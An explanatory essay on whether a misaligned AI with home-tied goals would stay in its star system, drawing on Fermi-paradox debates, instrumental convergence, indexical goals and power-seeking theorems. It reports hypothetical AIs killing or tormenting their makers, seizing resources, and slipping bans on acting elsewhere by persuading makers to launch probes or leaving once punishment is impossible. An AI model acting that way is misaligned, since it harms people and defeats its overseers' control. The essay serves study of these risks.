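# Whether an AI with goals tied to Earth or its creators would stay home

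## Why it matters whether an AI would leave its home planet

An artificial intelligence could end up with a home-tied goal, one whose success depends only on what happens to a particular planet, species or group of people. It might aim to guard, serve or torment them, for example. Writers on the long-run behaviour of very capable AI disagree about whether a machine with such a goal would stay in the planetary system where its makers built it or still send spacecraft far beyond. No such machine exists, so the evidence consists of argument, physics and simple models. The disagreement grew out of an older puzzle in astronomy about why nobody has found a trace of any other civilisation.

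### The silent sky

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, asks why humans have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere if the universe has so many places where it could arise. Astronomers have searched for sixty years without finding any of the signs listed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024): narrowband radio signals, laser pulses, giant structures passing in front of stars, or waste heat from industry on a vast scale.

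The economist Robin Hanson reasoned that something must stand between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, and named it the Great Filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of the filter as a "probability barrier". The paper argues that there may be no single obstacle, only the poor odds of surviving for long in a universe with many dangers.

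The number of stars gives a rough idea of how strong the filter must be. Telescopes can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> of them. *Superintelligence 27* (a 2015 post in an online reading group on a book by Bostrom) points out that if none has produced colonisers that we would notice, the chance of a star producing a visibly spreading civilisation is somewhere around one in 10<sup>22</sup>. Humanity's prospects depend on where the difficulty lies on the path from star to civilisation. If the hard part was the origin of life or some other early step, it is behind us, but if it comes after the stage we have reached, most civilisations like ours fail, and ours probably will too.

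### AI as the filter

Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that the hard part is still ahead of us and that it is AI, a possibility Bailey had raised a year earlier in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). Garrett argues that AI advances faster than spaceflight because it depends mostly on computation and data, while spaceflight has to contend with energy, materials and a hostile environment. A civilisation therefore reaches superintelligence, an AI far more capable than its makers, while all of its members still live on one planet and a single disaster can wipe them out.

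He estimates that a civilisation in this position stays detectable by radio for 100 to 200 years. He then puts that lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, a chain of factors that yields the number *N* of radio-communicating civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the biological and social factors Garrett takes another 0.1, which he describes as optimistic (biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller). That leaves

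*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

or one to two civilisations in the whole Galaxy, few enough for every search so far to have missed them.

Garrett describes two ways an AI's makers could die. In one, rival powers hand their weapons to AI systems, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys the AI systems along with everyone else. In the other, a superintelligence comes to see its makers as a nuisance and releases a lethal virus, which would not harm the machine. Garrett also says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy. Yet he concludes that biological and post-biological civilisations both collapse, and the scenario he spells out in his popular summary for The Conversation is again the war that destroys the AI systems too.

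The gap is large because *L* enters the equation directly. On Garrett's own figures, if each civilisation left behind a machine successor that stayed detectable for a million years, the Galaxy would hold about 10,000 of them now. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an otherwise sympathetic discussion of the paper, objects on the same point, arguing that a detectable period of one or two centuries may fit the biological makers, but that a machine culture that outlived them should turn up in the searches.

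### The visibility objection

That complaint is much older than Garrett's paper. Hanson made it in passing, in a parenthesis. Having warned that some disaster may lie between us and the stars, he added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly" was the usual word at the time for what most writers now call misaligned: an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended or would endorse.)

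*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, turned the remark into an argument and credited Katja Grace, a researcher on AI and the far future, with a more thorough treatment a couple of years before. Grace later ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 27*, which gives the argument as Kenzi Amodei put it to her. A rogue AI colonising the universe would be just as visible as its makers doing the same, Amodei reasoned, so as far as the filter is concerned either one counts as a success, and we see no successes. With its assumptions written out, the visibility objection goes like this:

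1. Many civilisations have reached roughly our stage, and something then stops almost all of them from spreading visibly.
2. Suppose that the thing that stops them is usually a misaligned AI, which destroys or displaces its makers.
3. The AI outlives its makers and is able to travel between the stars.
4. The AI wants something from beyond its home system, so it expands: it sends self-sustaining machines to other stars and uses the matter and energy there.
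5. Expansion on that scale would be visible from Earth, or would already have reached Earth.
6. We see nothing of the kind, and nothing has reached us.
7. So misaligned AI is not what usually stops civilisations like ours.

Garrett's war scenario denies step 3, while commenters on the 2012 post disputed step 5. Machines spreading at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy, roughly 100,000 light years, only about a century behind their own light, so a young civilisation in their path would see no sign of them until shortly before they arrived. Other commenters replied that if such fast expansion were common, it would have filled the Galaxy long ago and left few untouched planets on which anyone could arise as late as we did. The thread never settled the dispute, which depends on the contested practice of drawing conclusions from one's own existence.

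Step 4 is the one a home-tied goal puts in doubt. It is a claim about what the AI wants, and neither the lack of any detected signs of aliens nor the AI's abilities can establish it.

If all the steps in the argument hold, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* observes, then the more confident you are that a filter lies ahead of us, the less confident you should be that AI is the main danger, and vice versa. Amodei concluded that people should worry less about AI and more about whatever might strike before AI arrives. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller assumes that humanity can be in serious danger from the filter or from AI, but not both, and builds Bayesian models from that assumption. In these models, convincing evidence for both dangers can leave more room for hope than convincing evidence for just one.

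The people most worried about AI also accepted the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which existed largely to study the danger, replied to the 2012 post that his colleagues had always held that unfriendly AI makes the filter more puzzling rather than explaining it. He suspected, and hoped, that civilisations are rare for a reason nobody has spotted yet.

All of this reasoning weakens if misaligned AIs mostly stay at home. Many AIs in the Galaxy could then have killed their makers and gone no further without our seeing any sign of it, so a silent sky would be little comfort. One commenter on the 2012 post pointed out almost immediately that an AI whose goals did not involve acquiring resources outside its own solar system would leave nothing for us to see. Another made a similar point under *Superintelligence 27*, that an AI could wipe out a civilisation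 without then travelling across the universe.

### Why most goals seem to favour expansion

The defence of step 4 comes from a general theory of how intelligent agents behave. The theory distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help it achieve other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Its instrumental goals are easier to predict, because an agent with almost any final goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

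Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives" unless these were explicitly counteracted. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't feel a drive to fill in their tax returns, he notes, but most do it to avoid trouble. The prediction is about what serves an AI's goals, so it doesn't require the AI to want growth for its own sake.

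Bostrom argues that resources are useful because an agent with mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, such as faster thought, spare copies of itself or defences. He also points to self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination, which then travel on and do the same. Once an agent can make one that works, occupying a large part of the observable universe in effect takes only the resources needed to build and launch that probe, provided that nobody else lives there. Even a slight benefit would then justify the launch.

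Bostrom applies this argument even to an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about and no other action serves its goal better.

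Bostrom acknowledges limits to the thesis. If spaceflight takes too many resources, an agent may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He also concedes that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well. The thesis therefore gives a strong presumption that a capable agent will want more resources than it has, but it does not show that every final goal would lead an agent to expand into space.

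### The case for AIs that stay put

By 2014 the doubt about step 4 had become a positive argument, based on where misaligned AIs are likely to come from. Most would be accidents in projects trying to build a safe AI. Some would be military systems that went wrong, and a few might be built deliberately by extremists who wanted to end the world. In each case the makers would probably have given the AI a goal limited to their own planet. Cautious developers would do this with a prototype because a narrow goal is easier to reason about and does less damage if it is mistaken. Weapon designers would do it for efficiency, and a military with no presence around other stars has no reason to build a weapon with goals there. On this view AI could be the filter after all, with nearly all the AIs staying in the star system where they began.

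The argument that an AI with goals tied to Earth or its creators would stay home is better than it may look, because it does not require the AI to be weak, stupid or short-lived. But it assumes that the AI ends up with a goal about as narrow as the one its makers had in mind, and in an accident the two goals differ. The argument's proponent allowed that a badly made AI might colonise the universe although nobody had meant it to, and asked how likely that was. The argument also has to hold for nearly all such AIs, since a few exceptions might be enough to spread across the universe.

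Recent work on the Fermi question raises the same difficulty. Popov (2026) argues that rational machines would not expand at all, and traces human expansion to a wish for prestige. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this explanation of human expansion but denies that the conclusion applies to every AI, because what is rational depends on the goal. It names several goals that could justify sending out inconspicuous probes, including preserving life and reducing existential risk. An AI could hold either goal about a single planet and still have reason to act elsewhere.

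Early replies to the planet-local argument gave two reasons why an AI with goals tied to its home planet might still act elsewhere. The first is that energy helps with nearly any goal, and most of the energy in the universe lies outside the home system. But it is hard to see what an AI could want to do at home that would be worth the hundreds of thousands of years needed to occupy even one galaxy. The second is that a more advanced AI from elsewhere might one day arrive and wreck whatever the first one cares about. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* had already briefly made both points. It argued that a superintelligence that cared only about the space occupied by its home planet would still have reason to harvest the cosmos, partly to compute better ways of using that space and partly to build ever stronger defences around it. Bostrom did not estimate how much computing or defence the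 planet could use. This leaves open whether a home-tied goal needs anything the home system cannot supply and, if it does not, whether keeping the home safe would still require acting far away.

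## Goals about a place, a species or particular people

When someone first switches on a guardian AI, "protect Earth", "protect humans" and "protect the people alive today" describe much the same job. As people have children, die or move away, these goals begin to require different actions and give the AI different reasons to act in space. What the AI needs from other stars therefore depends on whether its goal is tied to the planet, the species or particular people.

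### Three kinds of tie

An agent that plans ahead has to rank possible histories of the world from better to worse, and its final goal determines the ranking. *U*(*h*) is how good a history *h* is according to that goal. Goals tied to a place, a species or particular people differ in which facts about *h* can change *U*(*h*).

- A goal tied to a place, such as Earth, gives two histories the same value whenever Earth goes through the same states in both, whatever happens elsewhere.
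- A goal tied to a kind, such as humans, gives two histories the same value whenever both contain the same humans leading the same lives, whoever and wherever they are.
- A goal tied to particular individuals works from a fixed list, for example the eight billion or so people alive on the day the AI starts up. Two histories have the same value whenever everyone on the list leads the same life in both.

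These definitions only work if "states" and "lives" are understood narrowly. The philosopher David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) uses a very broad sense, in which a thing's properties include inhabiting a world where mankind will someday live on at least five planets. If a person's life included properties like that, filling the Galaxy with paperclips would be something that happens to her, because she would live in a paperclip-filled Galaxy. Every goal would then be tied to her. So a life here means what goes on in a person's body, mind and immediate surroundings.

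A goal about a place also has to be defined carefully. Bostrom illustrated his argument with an AI that cares only about the space its home planet occupies. Earth travels its own diameter along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an AI that took this goal literally would soon care only about a patch of near-vacuum. In a sensible version of the goal, the space moves with the planet.

Goals tied to a place or to particular people both limit how much there is to care about. Earth can hold only so many people. With ordinary lifespans, everyone on a fixed list of people would be dead in little more than a century, and even if the AI could extend their lives enormously, births would never add to the list. Copying could still multiply the lives the AI cares about, if it can scan a brain and run the result as software, and if each copy counts as the original person. The people on the list can also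 travel, so a goal about them doesn't confine the AI's concern to one place.

A goal about a species is not limited to one place or to particular people. New humans can live wherever there is enough matter and energy to support them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, about a million billion times the present population of Earth, and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. An AI that wanted to make as many humans as possible happy would therefore have as good a reason to expand as one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. So would an AI that wanted as many humans as possible to suffer.

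"Keep humans safe" is harder to classify because it can mean at least three things. If the AI maximises the number of safe humans, it should produce more of them. If it minimises the number who come to harm, it does best with few humans or none. Most people would mean that whoever exists should be safe, which gives the AI more people to protect as the population grows but no reason to create more.

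Moral philosophers have argued over the same distinction. Sotala and Gloor describe the view that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. On this view, helping a million people who are in pain now comes before creating ten million happy new ones. They also quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably difficult to turn this neutrality about new people into an acceptable theory. A builder who meant the third reading might easily write down one of the other two.

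Even on the third reading, the AI has to deal with people who leave. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots from the planet Wing IV follow a directive to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. They spread to other worlds because people already live there, and they take away whatever could hurt anyone. An AI that started while everyone still lived on one planet might prefer to keep them there, since people are easier to guard in one place. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of the philosopher John Danaher's blog series on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a cruder example of such a shortcut, in which a robot that took Isaac Asimov's rule against letting humans come to harm literally might decide to put everyone in a coma.

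### "Earth" and "this planet"

A goal can identify its object by name or by the object's relation to whoever holds the goal. Words that refer in the second way are called indexicals. Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* that "I" refers to whoever says it, and that what an indexical refers to generally depends on the speaker, the time and the place. The same distinction applies to an AI's goal however the machine stores it, whether in words or not. Bostrom's examples of simple final goals include both kinds. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, is a goal about a named place. Maximising the paperclips in "its future lightcone", the region that the AI's actions could ever affect, is a goal about a region that depends on where and when the AI is.

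*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) gives the classic argument that indexicals, words such as "I", matter for action. Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry is making a mess would not explain this on its own, because it would stop him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. According to *Self-Locating Beliefs*, an overview in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perry's examples convinced many philosophers that some beliefs cannot be described without indexicals.

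Goals are closer to desires than to beliefs, and Lewis extended the point to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Suppose both are delighted with the world as it is. Then each wants every true proposition to be true and every false one to be false, so there is no further fact about the world for either to want. One of them could still come to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, which would be a new desire. Lewis concludes that the objects of desire are properties we want to have, and that wanting the world to be a certain way is a special case.

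In the notation above, a goal that names Earth has the form *U*(*h*), while a goal about "this planet" has the form *U*(*h*, *c*), where *c* specifies who holds the goal, where and when. A complete description of every planet in the Galaxy is enough to determine whether the first goal has been met, but the second also requires knowing where the AI is.

A goal that names Earth and a goal to protect "this planet" hardly differ in practice while an AI stays where it was built, but they differ as soon as there is a copy somewhere else. Lewis discusses a madman called Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to the belief, so that the two believe the same thing, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. An exact copy of a guardian AI, started up at another star, is in a similar position. If its goal names Earth, it still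 aims to protect Earth, but if its goal is to protect "this planet", it now aims to protect a different planet, though nothing inside it has changed, and the original may have created a rival.

A name needs something to connect it to the world, so this favours names less than it seems to. Perry describes two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and agree on which of its sentences are true, but disagree about where they are. Similarly, an AI that knew everything ever written about Earth could not guard it until it also believed something like "this is Earth", and if that belief were false, it would guard the wrong planet.

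The name also has to refer to the planet, presumably through a description, and descriptions can fail to pick out the right thing. Perry considers whether "I" might stand for a description he has in mind, such as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He points out that he might have forgotten shaving and gone to a different shop, in which case the description would not fit him. Similarly, "the planet where humans live" fits Earth today, but it would fit another planet if everyone moved there.

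A goal about "the people alive today" depends on what day the AI takes "today" to be. Lewis illustrates this kind of dependence on time with an insomniac who lies awake in much the same state of mind all night. He knows which night it is and that he spends it awake, but at each moment he doesn't know where in the night that moment falls. If the AI reads "today" once, when it starts, it gets a fixed list of people. If it reads the word afresh every morning, each birth adds a name, and the goal is tied to a kind rather than to particular individuals. It isn't clear that the second version would last, since an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present goals. On Monday the AI cares about Monday's list and can foresee that on Tuesday it will divide its efforts among more people, so it has a reason to fix the list on Monday.

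An AI's goal can also be tied to the AI itself. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gave the example of a wireheading AI, one that takes control of its own reward signal, as an AI that would leave no trace in the sky. "My reward" is about as indexical as a goal can be, since a copy elsewhere would pursue its own reward and not necessarily the original's.

Philosophers disagree about whether indexical thoughts play a distinctive part in explaining what people do. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the entire topic is an illusion. Perry (2022) replied in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he meant in 1979, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his reply devastating. The point about copies depends only on the fact that "this planet" refers to a different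 planet at Alpha Centauri than it does here, which both sides can accept.

### Guarding, tormenting, serving and killing

What the AI wants to do to the object of its goal matters as much as the goal's tie to that object. Guarding and tormenting are morally opposite, but both require the object to survive, so a guardian and a tormentor both need to protect it from outsiders.

Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is an extreme fictional case of an AI with a goal about particular people. A war computer called AM has killed all of humanity except five people, whom it has tortured underground for more than a century and must keep from killing themselves. When four die anyway, it cannot bring them back, so it reshapes the last man into something that can no longer harm itself. Sotala and Gloor list the story among fictional depictions of victims kept alive indefinitely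 under torture, and also mention the possibility of slaves being healed so that the cruelty can continue.

Protection is more valuable to an AI that cannot replace what it loses. An AI that torments humans in general can breed more of them, but Ellison's AM has only its five victims. Similarly, an AI that guards Earth or a particular person cannot recover from losing them, while one that guards the human species can rebuild it from any population that survives a disaster.

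The two goals are also uncomfortably close in design. Sotala and Gloor report a worry of Yudkowsky's that an AI maximising a representation *V* of what humans value would need only a small change, perhaps an accidental one, to maximise −*V* instead. Reversing the sign turns the best history into the worst and leaves untouched the question of which facts the goal depends on. If *V* depends only on what happens on Earth, then so does −*V*. A project that limited its guardian's concern to Earth and then made this mistake would have a tormentor whose concern was limited to Earth too. (Yudkowsky's suggested remedy is never to give the AI a complete representation of human values, so that there is nothing for the error to invert.)

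Serving particular people is different because whether the AI stays home depends on what they want. It has no reason to leave if they want a quiet life at home, but it has a strong reason if they want a galaxy. In one scenario that Sotala and Gloor consider, the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every human then alive control of a planet or a galaxy. Although the list of beneficiaries is fixed, the AI would have to acquire at least about eight billion planets. Under the narrow definition above, serving people is a home-tied goal only if what they want is a state of someone's body, mind or immediate surroundings, which owning a galaxy is not.

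Often nobody would know in advance whether such goals would keep an AI on Earth. Danaher describes a proposal of Bostrom's called indirect normativity, under which the AI would work out what its makers would have wanted if they had thought about it long and hard. The AI would have to work out whether that includes settling the stars. When a directive sets several tasks, much also depends on which takes priority. Williamson's robots must serve, obey and guard people, but guarding takes priority over obeying, so nobody can order them to go away.

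Of the four goals, only killing can be finished. An AI that wanted everyone on a fixed list dead would have nothing left to do once they were, apart from dealing with anyone who had escaped. If some of them had left on a ship fifty years earlier at a tenth of the speed of light, they would be five light years away, and the AI would have a reason to send something after them but no reason to occupy the space beyond. The goal "no humans anywhere, ever" is much more demanding because it covers the whole species. The AI would have to keep making sure that no survivors were hiding and that nobody was recreating humans from records. A few extremists might build a doomsday machine with either goal, perhaps without noticing which one they had given it.

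### Wanting only home and being barred from elsewhere

A goal about home does not limit where the AI may act. People confuse such a goal with a rule against acting elsewhere, because both seem to describe an AI that leaves the rest of the universe alone. An AI with a home-tied goal looks for the plan that is best for home among all the plans open to it, including those that leave the home system. A ban on acting elsewhere would rule out the plans that leave, but the AI's goal could still concern anything, even something on the far side of the Galaxy.

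Every plan in *A*<sub>home</sub> is also in *A*, so the best plan in *A* is at least as good for home as the best plan in *A*<sub>home</sub>. An AI with only a home-tied goal therefore stays put if and only if a plan that stays put is the best one available. As with Bostrom's paperclips, even a small benefit is enough reason to leave unless the expedition has drawbacks for home. Effects on other planetary systems don't count against leaving, because they fall outside the AI's narrow concern. Sotala and Gloor make a related point about an AI programmed to care only about humans, which could be indifferent to the suffering of every other mind, including the worker minds it creates for its own purposes.

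Bostrom's 2014 book proposes domesticity, which is closer to a ban. Specifying how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large would mean settling every trade-off in every situation that might come up. Bostrom thinks it may be more feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation, so he suggests, in a passage Danaher quotes, motivating it "to confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". The standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Builders could also put such a system in a physical container, which would be more secure if the AI had no wish to get out.

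*Superintelligence 14*, from Grace's reading group on the book, asks how to make an AI care only about a small part of the world and also not want to interfere with the larger world to improve that part. A goal tied to home meets the first condition but doesn't ensure the second. Danaher's example is an oracle. Even if it wants only to give correct answers, it has a reason to acquire vast resources to make sure they are correct. One member of the reading group was surprised that Bostrom expected domesticity to be easier than specifying values directly, given Bostrom's own paperclip example.

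A ban that worked would hold back an AI even where a home-tied goal would not, but it is hard to define what the ban should forbid. If it forbids any effect outside the home system, the AI can't switch on a lamp, because some of the light will leave the system. If it forbids only the AI's own journeys, the AI can persuade its makers to launch a probe or build a successor that no ban covers. Danaher worries that domesticity requires the AI to understand a small, contained impact as we do, which he considers a significant engineering challenge.

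It also matters whether the AI follows the ban as a final goal or only as an instrumental one. An AI that stays home because it expects punishment for leaving will leave once nobody can punish it. One that values not acting elsewhere for its own sake has a reason to preserve that value, pass it on to its successors and close the loopholes. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote on why a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop some technology. His reasons include a final value that requires it to abstain and an earlier binding commitment.

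Some writers on AI safety have proposed that the first advanced AIs should not think about alien civilisations or distant superintelligences at all, unless their makers are extremely confident in the AIs' values and robustness. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, an AI might in effect have to run one inside itself, and that one might take over. The AI might also give in to threats from a mind it had merely imagined, or come to believe that such a mind was simulating it. Nobody has yet named a task for which such an AI would need these thoughts, so its makers would lose little by forbidding them. The rule would be awkward to enforce, however, because a curious AI will naturally wonder why we see no signs of alien life. One critic found the concern unconvincing and thought that raising it would damage the field's credibility with other AI researchers.

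The proposal would remove one of the main reasons for a home-tied AI to act far away. An AI that never considers rivals at other stars has no reason to prepare for them, but it would also be helpless if one arrived. An AI that could think about other systems but not act beyond its own would be only slightly better off. It could see an attacker coming for years but do nothing until the attacker got close. Bans therefore conflict with the goals that cautious builders might combine them with. They also help explain a silent sky only if they usually remain in force after whatever accident made the AI misaligned, which nobody has shown.

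### Why builders might produce such goals

The planet-local argument relied on two motives, caution and military efficiency. A third is that narrow goals are easier to write down. Domesticity appeals to Bostrom partly because it is simpler to specify how an AI should behave in a smaller world, and his 2012 paper had already argued that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand is easier to build than one with human-like values. But simple goals aren't always local. Calculating the digits of pi, for example, is as simple as counting sand and has no natural stopping point.

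An AI's goals might become tied to particular people in other ways. One commenter in the reading group suggested telling the AI to adopt the aims of its designers and their backers, and leaving it to work out any compromise with the rest of humanity. Bostrom notes that an AI made by copying a person's brain in high fidelity might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Most people care far more about their own children, friends and country than about humans in general, so an AI that started from such a person might have goals tied to particular individuals even if no one chose those goals.

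The leading developers publish documents that say how their systems should behave, and none of the beneficiaries they name is a planet or a fixed list of people. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times during 2025, asks its models to be useful to users and developers as part of the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, says the models should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it, and should care about others they affect. "Humanity" is a kind, so it includes any number of people, wherever they live. "The user" is closer to an indexical, because it refers to a different person for each running copy of the model. These documents describe how an assistant should behave and don't claim to fix the final goal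 of a superintelligence, but a system that took them as its goal would be tied to beneficiaries whose number can grow.

Developers train current systems on examples and reward the behaviour they like, rather than writing goals in directly. All of those examples come from Earth. In them, "Earth", "this planet" and "the planet where humans live" refer to the same place, and all the humans come from there. A system could learn any of these goals and behave identically throughout training. The difference would appear only once there were people or copies of the system somewhere else, and by then the developers might no longer be able to correct the system.

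## Whether such a goal needs anything from beyond the home system

In 2014, a critic of the planet-local argument objected that energy is useful for nearly any goal. The argument's proponent replied that energy from other stars hardly matters to a local project, because fetching it takes so long and a powerful AI works so fast. An AI that can finish its job in ten years has no use for energy that takes five hundred years to arrive. This is the core of the case for staying in the home system, leaving aside rivals who might attack it.

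### How late the energy would arrive

Suppose an AI sends machines to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, to collect hydrogen and ship it home as fuel. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules. Getting that kilogram up to a tenth of the speed of light and stopping it again takes about 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules even with perfect engines, so shipping at that speed uses more energy than it delivers. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the trip uses only 1.4% of the cargo's energy but takes 420 years. A laser could send the energy home in 4.2 years, but it would need mirrors roughly 200 kilometres across at both ends. Machines would also have to travel there first and build the equipment, which would take decades at least.

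Computing is easier to import, because only the answer has to travel back. An AI could build computers around the other star, send them a question and receive the answer in about eight years plus the time the calculation takes.

The 2014 reply therefore holds only for quick projects. A guardian that might have to look after Earth for billions of years can easily wait 420 years. It would have no reason to fetch energy from elsewhere only if the home system already supplied everything it could use. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* stated this condition in 2012, saying that an AI needs outside resources only if its goal takes more energy than it has and lacks "a small, bounded success condition".

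### When an agent strips places it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the general claim that agents gather resources into a mathematical model. Their model universe has *n* separate regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there. These actions change the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region, and it depends only on the regions' final states.

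An agent is indifferent to a region if no change there affects its utility. An AI with a home-tied goal is indifferent to nearly every region in the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when such an agent will exploit a region anyway. Their answer relies on what they call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that yields at least as many resources as it uses. For example, solar panels take energy to make but produce more than they took.

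Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. The main theorem concerns a cheap lunch in region *i* and a plan *b* for the other regions, and it has three conditions:

1. Compatibility: the cheap lunch uses only resources that plan *b* leaves free.
2. Supply: at every step, the cheap lunch yields the extra resources that plan *b* needs.
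3. Gain: plan *b* does better than *u*.

If all three hold and the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from region *i*. If the agent cares a little about the region, and the most it could gain or lose there is Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub>, it still takes the resources whenever plan *b* is worth more than *u* + Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Distance and delay weaken the supply condition. In the model, resources gained in any region go into a common pool that the agent can use anywhere at the next step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares account for the resources needed to reach a region by making useful actions there unavailable until the agent has spent them, but nothing in their model represents a 420-year voyage home. The agent also loses nothing by waiting, because only the final state counts. A real guardian cares about what happens to Earth in the meantime, so late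 supplies are worth less to it.

A modest goal fails the gain condition instead, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own toy example can show. Each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn an ordered bit, a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, or it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. They show that it burns all but at most one of the bits in a region it ignores, provided that the other regions started with at least *m* zeros to fix. An agent that cares about only one home region has at most *m* zeros to fix, which takes at most *m* units of energy, and a single unspoiled neighbouring region can supply that much. The agent gains nothing by burning the rest of the universe. In the real case, Earth is the home region and the Sun is the neighbour.

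The agent also loses nothing by burning the rest. A weaker theorem in the paper applies here. If a compatible cheap lunch exists in a region the agent ignores, at least one optimal strategy exploits it, though others may not. For an AI that already has all it can use, going and staying are equally good, and even a slight advantage or drawback for home would decide between them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. He objects that earlier theorems of this kind depend on particular environments, such as one divided into separate regions with fixed rules for producing resources. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent has more power at a position in the tree if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes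 from there. To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that keeps all its present options and adds others. It is certain to choose that position if the new options extend the old ones in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, it can get a little more of it. The proof of the second result works for any agent that prefers some outcomes to others, including one with a home-tied goal. But control of a distant galaxy extends the AI's options only in directions that concern the galaxy, unless it also improves what the AI can do at home. If it doesn't, the second result doesn't apply, and the AI's choice is again a tie.

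Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is easy to please, because it finds most outcomes nearly perfect, mainly wants the power to rule out a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few excellent ones. A guardian of Earth is easy to please, since nearly every history in which Earth comes to no harm meets its standards. Tarsney expects the chance of near-absolute power to tempt most agents, except those whose prospects are already very good without it. He doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random draws, and he gives no general figure for how much likelier agents are to choose the more powerful option.

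### What the home system can supply

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) reports that Earth receives 1.73 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, about 9,000 times the power humanity uses. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, of which only one part in 2.2 billion reaches Earth. Nearly all the rest leaves the system unused.

A guardian couldn't use much of that surplus on Earth, because almost all energy used there ends up as heat that the planet has to radiate away. Extra power equal to 1% of the sunlight would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and extra power equal to 100% would warm it by more than 50 °C, even before the added water vapour in the air caused further warming. So an AI that wants Earth to stay habitable can't bring the output of another star to Earth, or even much more of the Sun's.

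It could spend the surplus on computers in space, perhaps to work out better ways of looking after the planet, as Bostrom suggested. But more computing power often helps less than one would expect. In a brute-force search through combinations of yes-or-no choices, each further choice doubles the work. If an AI turned all of the Galaxy's hundred billion or so stars into computers as powerful as one around the Sun, it could handle only about 37 more choices than it could at home.

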